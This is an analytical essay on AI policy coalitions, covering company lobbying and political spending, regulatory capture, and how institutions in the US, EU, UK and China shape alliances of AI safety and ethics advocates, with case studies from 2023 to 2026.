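OpenAI's record in California supports part of Niedermeyer's account, because it shows that the company wanted common standards before the Illinois dispute began. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a newsletter by nomadsvagabonds, reports that in August 2025 OpenAI asked California to let developers satisfy state rules by complying with federal or international frameworks. The newsletter criticised the request as a way around the state's safety law. SB 3444 contained a similar clause, which accepted European requirements or an agreement with a federal agency.

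That doesn't explain OpenAI's silence on the shield, which was the bill's main provision. Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", so the company is unlikely to have overlooked the shield. OpenAI probably welcomed it, or at least accepted it, and gave it up because of public criticism. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, leaves open whether the company had come to appreciate the danger or was responding to public opinion.

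Anthropic did better on the cost test because it publicly opposed SB 3444, a state liability shield that would have protected it too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had called a federal liability shield the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to unite behind, in an article excerpted on the California State Senate's *In The News* page. However, experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic probably gave up very little by opposing it, and its opposition made it look better than its main rival.

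The companies' support for SB 315 is harder to interpret. Transformer believes it was the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill, and New York had earlier dropped the same requirement from its law because of industry opposition. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors check whether a company complies with its own standards. A company with modest standards can therefore pass a strict audit. Illinois will also accept a federal standard as a substitute if it requires equally rigorous audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The endorsements are therefore consistent with the industry's wish for one national law as well as with a fear of catastrophe.

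### What political spending reveals

A company's spending can indicate how much a position matters to it, because a dollar spent on one candidate isn't available for another. Several AI donors fund super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give directly to candidates. Transformer reported the following aims and sums in 2026.

| Group | Reported backers | Aim | Reported spending |
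|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | "Tech friendly" policies | Almost $1 million for Representative Ritchie Torres and hundreds of thousands for Representative Rob Menendez |
| Public First and Public First Action | Anthropic; $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Public First | AI safety | $500,000 to Abundant Future |
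| Abundant Future | Garry Tan and Chris Larsen | Defeating Saikat Chakrabarti, a candidate for Congress in California | Not reported |

These groups account for only part of the money. As of a New York Times analysis in May 2026, Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's firm, was the largest donor in the midterm elections. It had given $115.5 million, counting all its contributions and not only those related to AI.

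The investors' groups took different positions on SB 315. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed the bill. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, declared its support only after the bill had passed. Because that endorsement could not affect the vote, it is almost no evidence of what the group believed.

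OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future in May, although its president, Brockman, is one of the committee's donors. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's public affairs, told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way". Brockman may give money for his own reasons, so a coder should record him and the company separately. But the company's statement doesn't prove that its leaders had stopped funding the campaign.

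The choice of candidates also explains Public First Action's gift to Abundant Future. Wiener, the author of SB 53, was running against Chakrabarti. Tan heads Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had opposed Wiener's earlier safety bill. A safety group and a critic of safety legislation therefore helped the same candidate, which makes this a coalition of convenience. The payment alone would wrongly suggest that they shared beliefs.

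The donations to Public First are better evidence that Amodei cares about AI safety than a statement would be, but $1 million is small compared with Anthropic's valuation. Electing supporters of strict testing could also help a company that markets itself as careful.

### A letter and an accord

AI companies also endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July 2026. Anthropic's endorsement was consistent with its earlier positions. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the company had already asked for a way to slow or pause frontier development and had warned about AI systems improving themselves.

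An endorsement doesn't itself slow development, however. A company gives something up for its position only when it delays a model while a rival continues, or supports a law that would make it do so. A company that offers to slow down if everyone else does may sincerely fear a race, or it may expect that the condition will never be met. A pause that preserved the existing ranking would also suit whichever company was ahead. The bill from Sanders and Casar offers a better test, because it would make a pause binding on every developer. A company that endorsed the letter but lobbied against that pause would need to explain what kind of pacing it wanted.

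The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is even weaker evidence of what its signatories believe. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump, according to NDTV Profit (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

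OpenAI and Anthropic had already endorsed a legal duty to undergo audits in Illinois, so their voluntary promise added little. For a company that opposed such laws, signing could be an easy way to argue that they were unnecessary. Because all six companies signed, the signatures don't show which of them fear catastrophe. Their later actions could still provide evidence, for instance if one company publishes an auditor's damaging findings or another replaces an auditor who reports such findings.

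### Bootleggers, Baptists and the charge of capture

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle named a familiar pattern in regulation "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to meet. The Baptists made a respectable public argument for the ban, so the bootleggers could profit without publicly supporting it.

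In the AI version of this account, catastrophic-risk advocates are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers. The danger for the advocates is that the developers will support the clauses that hurt smaller competitors and weaken the ones that make models safer. Andreessen, Bannon and *Dossier* have all made versions of a related charge, regulatory capture, which is that companies will gain control of the rules and officials meant to restrain them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Amodei replied that his company had supported exempting businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue from SB 53.

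The Illinois audit requirement has a similar exemption. The requirement applies only to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The exemption is a good answer to the claim that audits would crush start-ups, but it doesn't help companies just above the threshold. Anthropic said in May that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. If an audit costs every company the same, the cost as a share of revenue is about 94 times larger for a developer earning $500 million than for Anthropic.

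The charge of regulatory capture fits SB 3444 much better. The bill's liability shield covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations or with computing costs above $100 million. A start-up whose cheaper model helped cause the same disaster would have had no such protection. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, so the usual accusation against Anthropic is wrong in this case.

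The charge is also weaker evidence about beliefs than it seems. A company can be both bootlegger and Baptist, profiting from a rule it sincerely supports, and a rule that enriches its supporters may still prevent harm. Critics of safety rules have interests too, since investors in start-ups would benefit from fewer obligations. Advocates who work with a developer can protect themselves by checking who sets the thresholds, who appoints the auditor and which clauses the company tries to change.

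### Advocacy groups with few donors

Advocacy groups deserve the same scrutiny, because a group that depends on one or two donors has a material interest in keeping them. Transformer reports that foreign donors, including the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, gave nearly $40 million to groups calling for a moratorium on American data centres. The payments alone don't show whether the donors influenced what these groups wanted or chose groups that already agreed with them.

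The order of events can help distinguish shared beliefs from commercial interests. The Secure AI Project supported the Illinois audit bill from its original version, before OpenAI endorsed it, so it can't have been following OpenAI's lead. Disagreements between a group and its funder also help. The American Federation of Teachers has a $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI, yet it urged elementary schools to avoid chatbots such as ChatGPT. That is decent evidence of independence, although a funder may tolerate criticism that threatens only a small part of its business.

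For Public First Action, a comparable test would be whether it supported a candidate who was strong on AI safety but wanted to stop Anthropic from training larger models. Helping such a candidate would show that the group's beliefs could outweigh its funder's interests. If it always found a reason to support someone else, its partners should assume that those interests limit its support.

Sincere beliefs also don't protect a group that depends on one donor. A charity that receives four-fifths of its income from a single donor may have to close when that donor loses interest, and its alliances would then end even though the partners still agreed.

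## How institutions in the US, EU, UK and China shape coalitions

An ally with sincere beliefs and secure funding is still of little use if it can't influence anyone who makes policy decisions. Who makes those decisions depends on the political system. A group concerned with catastrophic AI risk may need votes from both parties in Washington, while a similar group in London may only need to persuade a few ministers.

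### The two dimensions

European scholars complained that the advocacy coalition framework assumed American-style politics, with weak parties, well-organised interest groups and many places to lobby. Sabatier and Weible responded in 2007 by adding the coalition opportunity structure, the lasting institutional features that determine how much agreement a policy needs and who has access to policymaking.

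The first dimension is the degree of agreement that a major policy change requires. Switzerland and Austria have strong norms of consensus, and the United States has many points at which somebody can block a bill. In Britain, by contrast, one party usually governs alone with no more than about 45 per cent of the vote, and in authoritarian states a minority rules. Where change requires more agreement, Sabatier and Weible expect coalitions to admit more members, share information with opponents and suffer less from the devil shift.

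The second dimension, openness, depends on how many bodies a proposal must pass through and how easily outsiders can reach each one. In closed systems, coalitions have fewer members. The table extends this reasoning to partners who share only secondary beliefs, whom Sabatier and Weible do not discuss.

| | Open to outside groups | Largely closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Much agreement needed** | Large, loose coalitions that often compromise. Secondary-only partners are very valuable because they bring votes the others lack. | Small coalitions of recognised organisations that compromise heavily. A secondary-only partner is valuable if it has a seat at the table. |
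| **Little agreement needed** | Many groups compete for the favour of the majority and seldom compromise with the minority. Most partners are replaceable. | Small coalitions close to the executive, with little compromise. A partner is valuable if the executive listens to it. |

When a policy needs broad agreement to pass, partners who can supply the missing votes can also withhold them, so they are more valuable to a coalition and can demand more from it.

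The main test of the first dimension is *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, which used surveys of 551 organisations active in climate policy in nine countries. It measured how far each organisation's views differed from those of its long-term partners on the ten questions that most divided the country. In Finland, where institutions share power most widely, the average difference was 1.15 points on a five-point scale, and organisations had about 18 partners each. In South Korea, where institutions concentrate power most, the figures were 0.78 points and seven partners.

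The pattern held after the researchers accounted for the types of organisation that answered, and they found no sign that less conflict explained it. But it weakened when they left out Finland or South Korea, and Japan, which shares power widely, had the most like-minded partners of all. The Japanese survey followed the Fukushima nuclear accident, which made nuclear power bitterly controversial, and a shock of that kind may outweigh the influence of institutions.

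The sample included none of the four systems compared here. The researchers also tested a second index, which measures how far countries divide power between national and regional levels, and found it unrelated to anything else they measured. They think this index has more to do with openness, so the second dimension still lacks good evidence.

### Three structures in the United States

Congress is open to advocates, but passing a law requires broad agreement. A bill needs majorities in both chambers, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Since 41 senators can block most bills, opponents of AI regulation need fewer allies than its supporters do. A bill to regulate frontier AI needs Republican votes, so family conservatives and populists are valuable allies for advocates concerned about catastrophic risk, even if the allies disagree with them about a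 treaty with China.

Researchers can derive two predictions about American coalitions. Sabatier and Weible emphasise the need for large majorities, which should produce inclusive alliances. The index used in the climate study gives more weight to party competition, which suggests that a two-party country with winner-takes-all elections should produce alliances of like-minded groups. The political scientist Arend Lijphart, who devised the index, treats the United States as an exception because of its federalism. The wide range of groups behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration fits the first prediction, though endorsing a text requires little commitment.

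A bill needs much less agreement in a state where one party holds the governorship and both chambers. Colorado Democrats could pass their 2021 insurance bill without Republican votes, so Republican partners would have added little. The governor may still veto a bill, as Gavin Newsom did with California's SB 1047 in 2024. In that situation, a partner with influence over the governor could be worth more than dozens of sympathetic legislators.

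The White House is a third structure, where a president can act alone within limits set by courts and existing laws. Bannon's preference for executive action would make him a central partner there and leave Sanders with little to contribute, whereas a bill in Congress might need the supporters of both men. The dispute over federal preemption is therefore partly about which of these structures will set AI policy.

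### How different groups entered the EU's AI Act

European Union laws need broad agreement, although Sabatier and Weible do not place the EU on their two dimensions. The Commission proposes a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both accept it. In the Council, a law normally needs the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Coalitions' access to decision-makers varies from stage to stage, as it did for the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT.

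Anyone could answer the European Commission's 2020 consultation, but the outline under discussion predated general-purpose models becoming a major political issue. The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for them. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to have them covered, and in December 2022 the Council agreed to let the Commission extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones.

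The European Parliament gave campaigners better access. Its June 2023 position, adopted by 499 votes to 28, would have required developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. It would also have required developers of generative models to publish a summary of their copyrighted training material. Creators and civil rights groups therefore had an interest in rules that catastrophic-risk advocates wanted for other reasons.

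National companies could influence the law more effectively through their governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules on foundation models. Binding rules would have applied to two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Blocking the law required at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The three countries hold about 47 per cent, so they needed only one more government.

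The December 2023 compromise on the EU AI Act gave several groups something. All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, which creators wanted. Developers of the riskiest models must also test them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents, while many open models are exempt from some documentation requirements. Supporters did not have to agree on the purpose of the whole law, so partners who shared only secondary beliefs were useful.

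The duties still needed detail, so the Commission's AI Office had independent experts draft a code of practice with nearly 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, chaired work on its safety provisions, and developers attended separate workshops. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write formal technical standards, which mainly concern high-risk systems. Drafting these standards takes technical knowledge and years of meetings, so large companies can take part much more easily than small charities.

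In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because these standards were delayed and companies would otherwise have had to meet high-risk duties before they existed. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the changes took effect on 27 July. They postponed most high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

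The high-risk duties cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing, so the delay hurt AI ethics advocates most. The Commission's proposal left the duties on the most capable models largely unchanged, so a catastrophic-risk group could keep its own gains without defending those of its former partners. Whether such groups lobbied against the delay would be good evidence of how much they shared with the ethics advocates, since they had little of their own at stake. There was more to argue over even after the Omnibus, because in 2026 the Commission was consulting on guidelines for deciding which systems count as high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

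### Executive control in the United Kingdom

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass most of what it wants. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models (quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*), and the party then won a large majority. But Osborne Clarke reports that the programme of 37 bills the King announced on 13 May 2026 contained no plans for further AI regulation.

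*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the UK government was still struggling in October to agree how far its AI rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers had not introduced a bill or lost a vote. In December, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that ministers would seek common international safeguards before introducing a dedicated law.

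Without a frontier AI bill to amend, advocates have to persuade departments, the prime minister's office and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that AISI isn't a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. But AISI does have influence with the prime minister. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks, and he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

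Catastrophic-risk researchers who understand model testing can offer AISI much more than a union or a children's charity can. Sabatier and Weible list six resources that coalitions use: formal authority, public opinion, information, supporters who will campaign, money and skilful leadership. In this part of British AI policy, information matters more than the number of supporters. A broad alliance may therefore add little influence unless ministers begin to fear its public campaign.

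Parliament is easier to reach but has less control. The committee identified ten gaps in British rules, including no mandatory incident reporting, no statutory access to models and no power to halt deployment. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords had called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Ministers can decline to act on either the committee's findings or the Lords members' request.

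The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offers a partial substitute for a frontier law. AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised on 12 October to amend it to address loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects that the plans place no obligation on developers. She adds that even incident reporting might apply only to essential-service operators that suffer an attack.

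The government tabled its amendment a week later, and people disagreed about how broad it was. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interprets it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. *Cyber security* (Miller) describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident in which someone loses control of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to send her one in writing.

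Both may have a point, because much depends on rules that ministers will write later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. Smith complains that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving almost no time for scrutiny. A group with contacts in the department could have prepared for the clause in advance, while others had a few days to read it and find allies.

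### The British dispute over copyright

In December 2024 the UK government gave creators a specific proposal to oppose when it consulted on letting AI companies train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The consultation received more than 11,500 responses. According to the government's progress report a year later, 88 per cent of those who used the online questionnaire wanted AI companies to be required to get a licence in every case, and 3 per cent supported the opt-out, the government's preferred option.

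More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest, and national newspapers joined the campaign. The House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make companies disclose which works they had used. The Commons removed them, and the bill became law in June 2025 without the disclosure requirement. Ministers had to publish a report on the subject instead, and in March 2026 they said they no longer had a preferred option.

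A large coalition can thus make a British government abandon a plan, but creators have not obtained the law they wanted, and the King's Speech two months later did not mention copyright and AI. Creators could mobilise because they had an existing legal right to defend, strong trade bodies and a bill already before Parliament. Frontier safety advocates, by contrast, want new duties, which only ministers can realistically deliver.

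A licensing system would satisfy most of the creators, so their success doesn't mean they would help catastrophic-risk advocates. According to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026), the 2026 programme included bills on facial recognition, digital identity and police reform. These bills give AI ethics advocates reasons to campaign in Parliament, while frontier AI policy is still made largely inside the government.

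### Coalitions found in Chinese news

Sabatier and Weible describe authoritarian systems as having restricted participation and weak norms of compromise. China's top leaders can impose a policy that many people oppose. However, *Dynamics of policy change in authoritarian countries*, which traces four national policies, finds that state bodies can resist a change through several channels and make it slow and difficult. Media reports on particular incidents can mobilise public pressure, but that influence is sporadic.

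*The Dragon's Global AI Dream*, presented to the British International Studies Association in June 2025, examines AI policy in China. The researchers applied discourse network analysis to statements in Chinese news media from 2013 to 2023 to find coalitions among companies, civic groups and government bodies. They conclude that actors outside government played an important part in forming the 2017 national AI plan, which focused on the domestic economy.

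Central and local governments then became more active. The researchers found that the dominant coalition's policy-core belief changed. The coalition first saw AI as a way to upgrade Chinese industry, and later as a way to lead global AI governance in competition with the United States. The conference abstract describes only this coalition and doesn't give the number of rival coalitions.

Under the framework, policy-core beliefs rarely change within about a decade. Li and Wong suggest a possible mechanism in their study of Chinese birth control policy from 1980 to 2015. A higher authority is more likely to impose a major change when it learns that the change would help it adapt to new conditions and serve its political interests. The new belief about AI may therefore have come from the leadership, and companies may have adjusted what they said to match.

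In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) also emphasise the leadership's role. They argue that Chinese policy has cycled between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China saw its technological and economic position. If they are right, mapping coalitions could show each change in official policy without explaining why it happened.

### Whether "advocacy coalition" means the same in China

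Li and Weible (2021), in *China's Policy Processes and the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, reviewed 81 applications of the framework to China and concluded that they confirm its main hypotheses, including the existence of stable, competing coalitions. On the Nu River, an environmental coalition opposed a state-led plan for 13 dams, and the government reduced the number to four after the premier intervened. Li and Wong found two expert-led minority coalitions that challenged the dominant one on birth control.

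In *Analysis of the Relevance of the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, Sengchaleun, Hakim and colleagues (2022) classify 15 studies, mostly of China. Twelve found two or three coalitions and three found only one. These counts may overstate how common competition between coalitions is, because researchers who looked for coalitions may have chosen policies on which people were known to disagree.

The other answer is that the same term describes a different kind of group in China. Li and Weible's earlier review of 51 Chinese articles, *Understanding China's Policy Processes*, found that conflict was fairly low and mostly occurred among elites, that advocacy groups deliberately avoided confrontation, and that policy change was largely top-down. It also warned that few of the studies described their methods in detail or tested hypotheses. That warning weakens the later review's positive conclusion,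 because both reviews cover applications published between 2006 and 2017 and may share many studies.

In China, the term "coalition" is useful for describing officials, experts and companies who compete to influence a decision. It is much less reliable for describing shared beliefs, because an organisation may repeat the official line to stay safe or keep quiet about a serious disagreement. Researchers can't use news reports to distinguish these cases.

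This makes the prediction about secondary-only partners very hard to test in China. Suppose a Chinese company and a group of safety researchers both support testing models before release, and then the government decides to accelerate frontier development. The researchers may stop criticising the company because they changed their minds or because criticism had become risky. An apparently lasting alliance would therefore be weak evidence that the two groups share policy-core beliefs. Private interviews and records of which experts each ministry consulted before the decision would help.

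### Duties on frontier developers in the four systems

The table compares binding duties on developers of the most capable models in December 2026.

| System | Agreement needed | Openness | Main duties | Most useful kind of partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Much | High | No general frontier safety law | One that brings votes from the other party |
| US states | Varies, less under one-party control | High | California requires published safety plans and incident reports; Illinois has added independent audits | One with influence over the majority party or the governor |
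| EU | Much | High at first, lower in final talks and standard-setting | Testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for the riskiest general-purpose models | One with access at a stage the others can't reach |
| UK | Little, once ministers agree | Medium | No general frontier safety law; AISI tests models by voluntary agreement | One that ministers or AISI trust |
| China | Little at the top, more among state bodies | Low | Security assessments and registration for some public services, with an emphasis on content | One with an official sponsor |

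The EU needs a great deal of agreement to pass a law and has a broad set of AI duties, while Britain needs much less agreement and has no such set. Institutions alone therefore can't explain which political systems regulate AI. The two dimensions concern how advocates build coalitions, and a government that can easily pass a law may still not want one.

Dependence on foreign companies probably explains some of the British reluctance. American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, as the Commons committee points out. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration had earlier prevented testing bodies outside the United States from examining such models, and in October AISI had only just resumed its work on them. Smith fears that regulation would delay access further. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed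 or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no law on frontier AI, so other rules or commercial decisions must account for at least part of its 7 per cent.

Differences between the systems also affect how to interpret the end of an alliance. Suppose a catastrophic-risk group works with American conservatives on a bill in Congress, then turns to legislation in California and stops working with them. The group may have stopped because it no longer needs Republican votes. If so, an analyst who attributed the split to policy-core beliefs would wrongly count it as evidence for the framework.

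## Judging whether an alliance broke, with cases from 2023 to 2026

Two groups can stop working together without a quarrel, because they moved to another legislature, ran out of money or got what they wanted. Testing the prediction about partners who share only secondary beliefs therefore requires a definition of a break that observers can apply without first deciding what caused it.

### What counts as a break

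Two groups that coordinated before have broken with each other if they do at least one of the following:

- take opposed positions on the same decision, such as a bill or a ballot measure
- stop drafting, lobbying and planning together while they still have a shared aim to pursue
- attack each other's motives or honesty in public

Groups often go quiet between legislative sessions, so an analyst should wait for a new occasion to coordinate, such as a successor bill, before concluding that they have stopped. Criticism of a clause shouldn't be counted as an attack on an ally. Judging pairs of groups is also better than judging whole coalitions, since a coalition may lose one member and keep the rest.

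An alliance that dissolves after winning the law it sought has ended without breaking. Groups that never coordinated had no alliance to break. Counting their arguments as breaks would make the framework look more successful than it is, because people with different policy-core beliefs often argue.

A case tests the prediction only if earlier evidence shows that the partners agreed on secondary matters alone, and if a decision then forced them to take a position on a policy-core matter.

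A single case, however clear, proves little because alliances of every kind fail. Suppose ten pairs of partners who agree only on secondary beliefs and ten pairs who share policy-core beliefs all face a policy-core decision. If seven of the secondary-only pairs break up and only two of the others do, the level of belief that partners share seems to matter. If six of the others break up instead of two, something else is probably ending the alliances, perhaps a shortage of funds.

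### Defection in older policy fields

Jenkins-Smith, St. Clair and Woods (1991), in *Explaining Change in Policy Subsystems*, used testimony from congressional hearings between 1969 and 1987 to study who stayed and who defected in the American conflict over offshore oil and gas. Oil companies and environmental groups mostly remained on opposite sides, while government agencies were more likely to move. An agency answers to elected politicians, so it may leave an alliance after an election even if no one at the agency has changed their mind.

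The most relevant study is Zafonte and Sabatier's *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process* (2004), which covers car pollution control. They suspected that scholars disagreed about how long coalitions last because few had followed one field for long and most had not separated fundamental interests from secondary ones. They coded organisations' testimony on the subject from 1963 to 1989 and found that coalitions of interest groups, legislators, local governments and agencies stayed relatively stable, even through the oil embargo of 1973–74 and the elections of 1980.

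Zafonte and Sabatier found little support for the hypothesis that broad beliefs are more stable than narrow ones. This is a problem for the framework, under which partners should give up secondary positions before policy-core ones. If organisations hold on to both equally, a dispute over a reporting deadline could end an alliance as easily as a dispute over who should control AI. The finding isn't conclusive, because it rests on testimony, which records what an organisation tells legislators, and a lobbyist may repeat the same narrow demand for years out of habit. Testimony also can't show whether organisations with similar positions planned together.

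*The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* (Collantes, 2006) used testimony from the state's biennial reviews of its electric-car rules between 1990 and 2004 to group organisations by their beliefs. The groups lasted to some extent, but less than those in previous studies. A review every two years gives organisations repeated reasons to reconsider their positions, and AI companies have such reasons much more often.

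None of this research explains well why coalitions change. In *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change*, Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt say that scholars still poorly understand how outside events alter coalitions. In *Sharpening Advocacy Coalitions* (2020), Weible, Ingold and colleagues classify coalitions by comparing them with an ideal one, whose members share beliefs and coordinate over a long period, but they don't offer a test of why coalitions fail. A group of organisations that unites for one bill may lack shared beliefs or may not last long. Its early end isn't necessarily a failure, because its members may have wanted only a coalition of convenience.

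### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. It also proposed audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the environmental costs of large language models, the biases in their training data, and people's tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding.

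Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, published a reply on DAIR's website within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including the one on watermarks. But they accused its supporters of spreading fear and hype about imaginary digital minds while ignoring the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted rules requiring developers to document their training data and answer for what their products do.

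This was a policy-core dispute because it concerned what the problem is and whose welfare comes first. It was not a break, since there is no sign that the four authors had ever drafted or lobbied with the institute. Citing a paper isn't coordination, and authors can't prevent others from citing their work. The case therefore doesn't test the prediction, although journalists often describe it as a split between AI safety and AI ethics.

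The reply is still some evidence about why an alliance did not form. The two sides agreed on several instruments, but the four authors objected to the institute's longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Belief homophily would lead one to expect that agreement on instruments would not be enough to bring them together. Distrust would also explain the outcome. Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google in the dispute surrounding the paper, and Elon Musk, who ran several technology companies, was among the letter's most prominent signatories. Deep-core disagreement and personal distrust would have produced the same reply, so the text can't show which mattered more.

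### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons. Three organisations sponsored the bill together, so this time there was an alliance to observe. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns against catastrophic risk. Economic Security California Action focuses mainly on economic power and inequality. Encode Justice, now Encode AI, had worked on both algorithmic bias and AI safety.

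Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Musk also supported the bill, although it would have applied to Musk's own AI company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recalls that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley took a position. OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz, the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes in July. After Wiener accepted many of them in August, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

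| Dispute | What happened | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Should a state or Congress regulate frontier models? | The bill kept state rules; OpenAI wanted federal ones | Policy core |
| Must developers of open models be able to shut them down? | An amendment limited the duty to copies under the developer's control | Policy core for open-source developers, secondary for most sponsors |
| Should California create a new agency for frontier models? | An amendment removed it | Policy core if nobody else could enforce the rules, otherwise secondary |
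| May the state sue before a harm occurs? | An amendment allowed this only for an imminent threat | Borderline |
| How careful must a developer be? | "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" | Secondary |
| Which models does the bill cover? | An amendment added a cost threshold of $100 million | Secondary |

The sponsors accepted the loss of the new agency and kept campaigning for the bill. If they had seen the agency as the only way to give the public authority over developers, they would have given up their policy core to keep smaller provisions, which is the opposite of what the framework expects. They more likely saw the agency as one instrument among several, because California's attorney general could still sue developers.

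Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A dispute over model size is normally secondary, but Newsom was also questioning whether the law should regulate models or their uses. His veto did not divide the sponsors, because he had never been part of their alliance.

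Encode and Economic Security California Action later sponsored SB 53, the bill's successor, with the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53, but there is no sign that it opposed the bill or fell out with its former co-sponsors. Anthropic moved closer to the sponsors by endorsing SB 53, which required less of developers than the earlier bill.

SB 1047 does not test the prediction either, because its sponsors never had to choose between their different aims. They could all support both the bill's safety duties and its plan for a public computing cluster, which would have given researchers and start-ups an alternative to large companies' machines. An amendment that removed only the duties or only the cluster would have been a better test.

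The sponsors kept cooperating after a major defeat, which suggests that losing doesn't by itself end such alliances. They may have stayed together because they shared policy-core beliefs about public authority, because Wiener wrote both bills and already had their trust, or because the same companies opposed both bills. The devil shift would strengthen that last motive. These explanations are hard to separate without evidence of what each sponsor would have refused to give up.

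### The agreement between OpenAI and Common Sense Media

In 2025, Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a California bill to keep unsafe companion chatbots away from children. Its *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* lists Tech Oversight California, Encode, the Tech Justice Law Project and the state's paediatricians among the bill's supporters. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, its founder, James Steyer, blamed the veto on pressure from the "Big Tech Lobby".

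Common Sense then proposed a California ballot measure with new restrictions, and OpenAI responded with a rival measure. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law. Under the terms of both, the measure with more votes would prevail.

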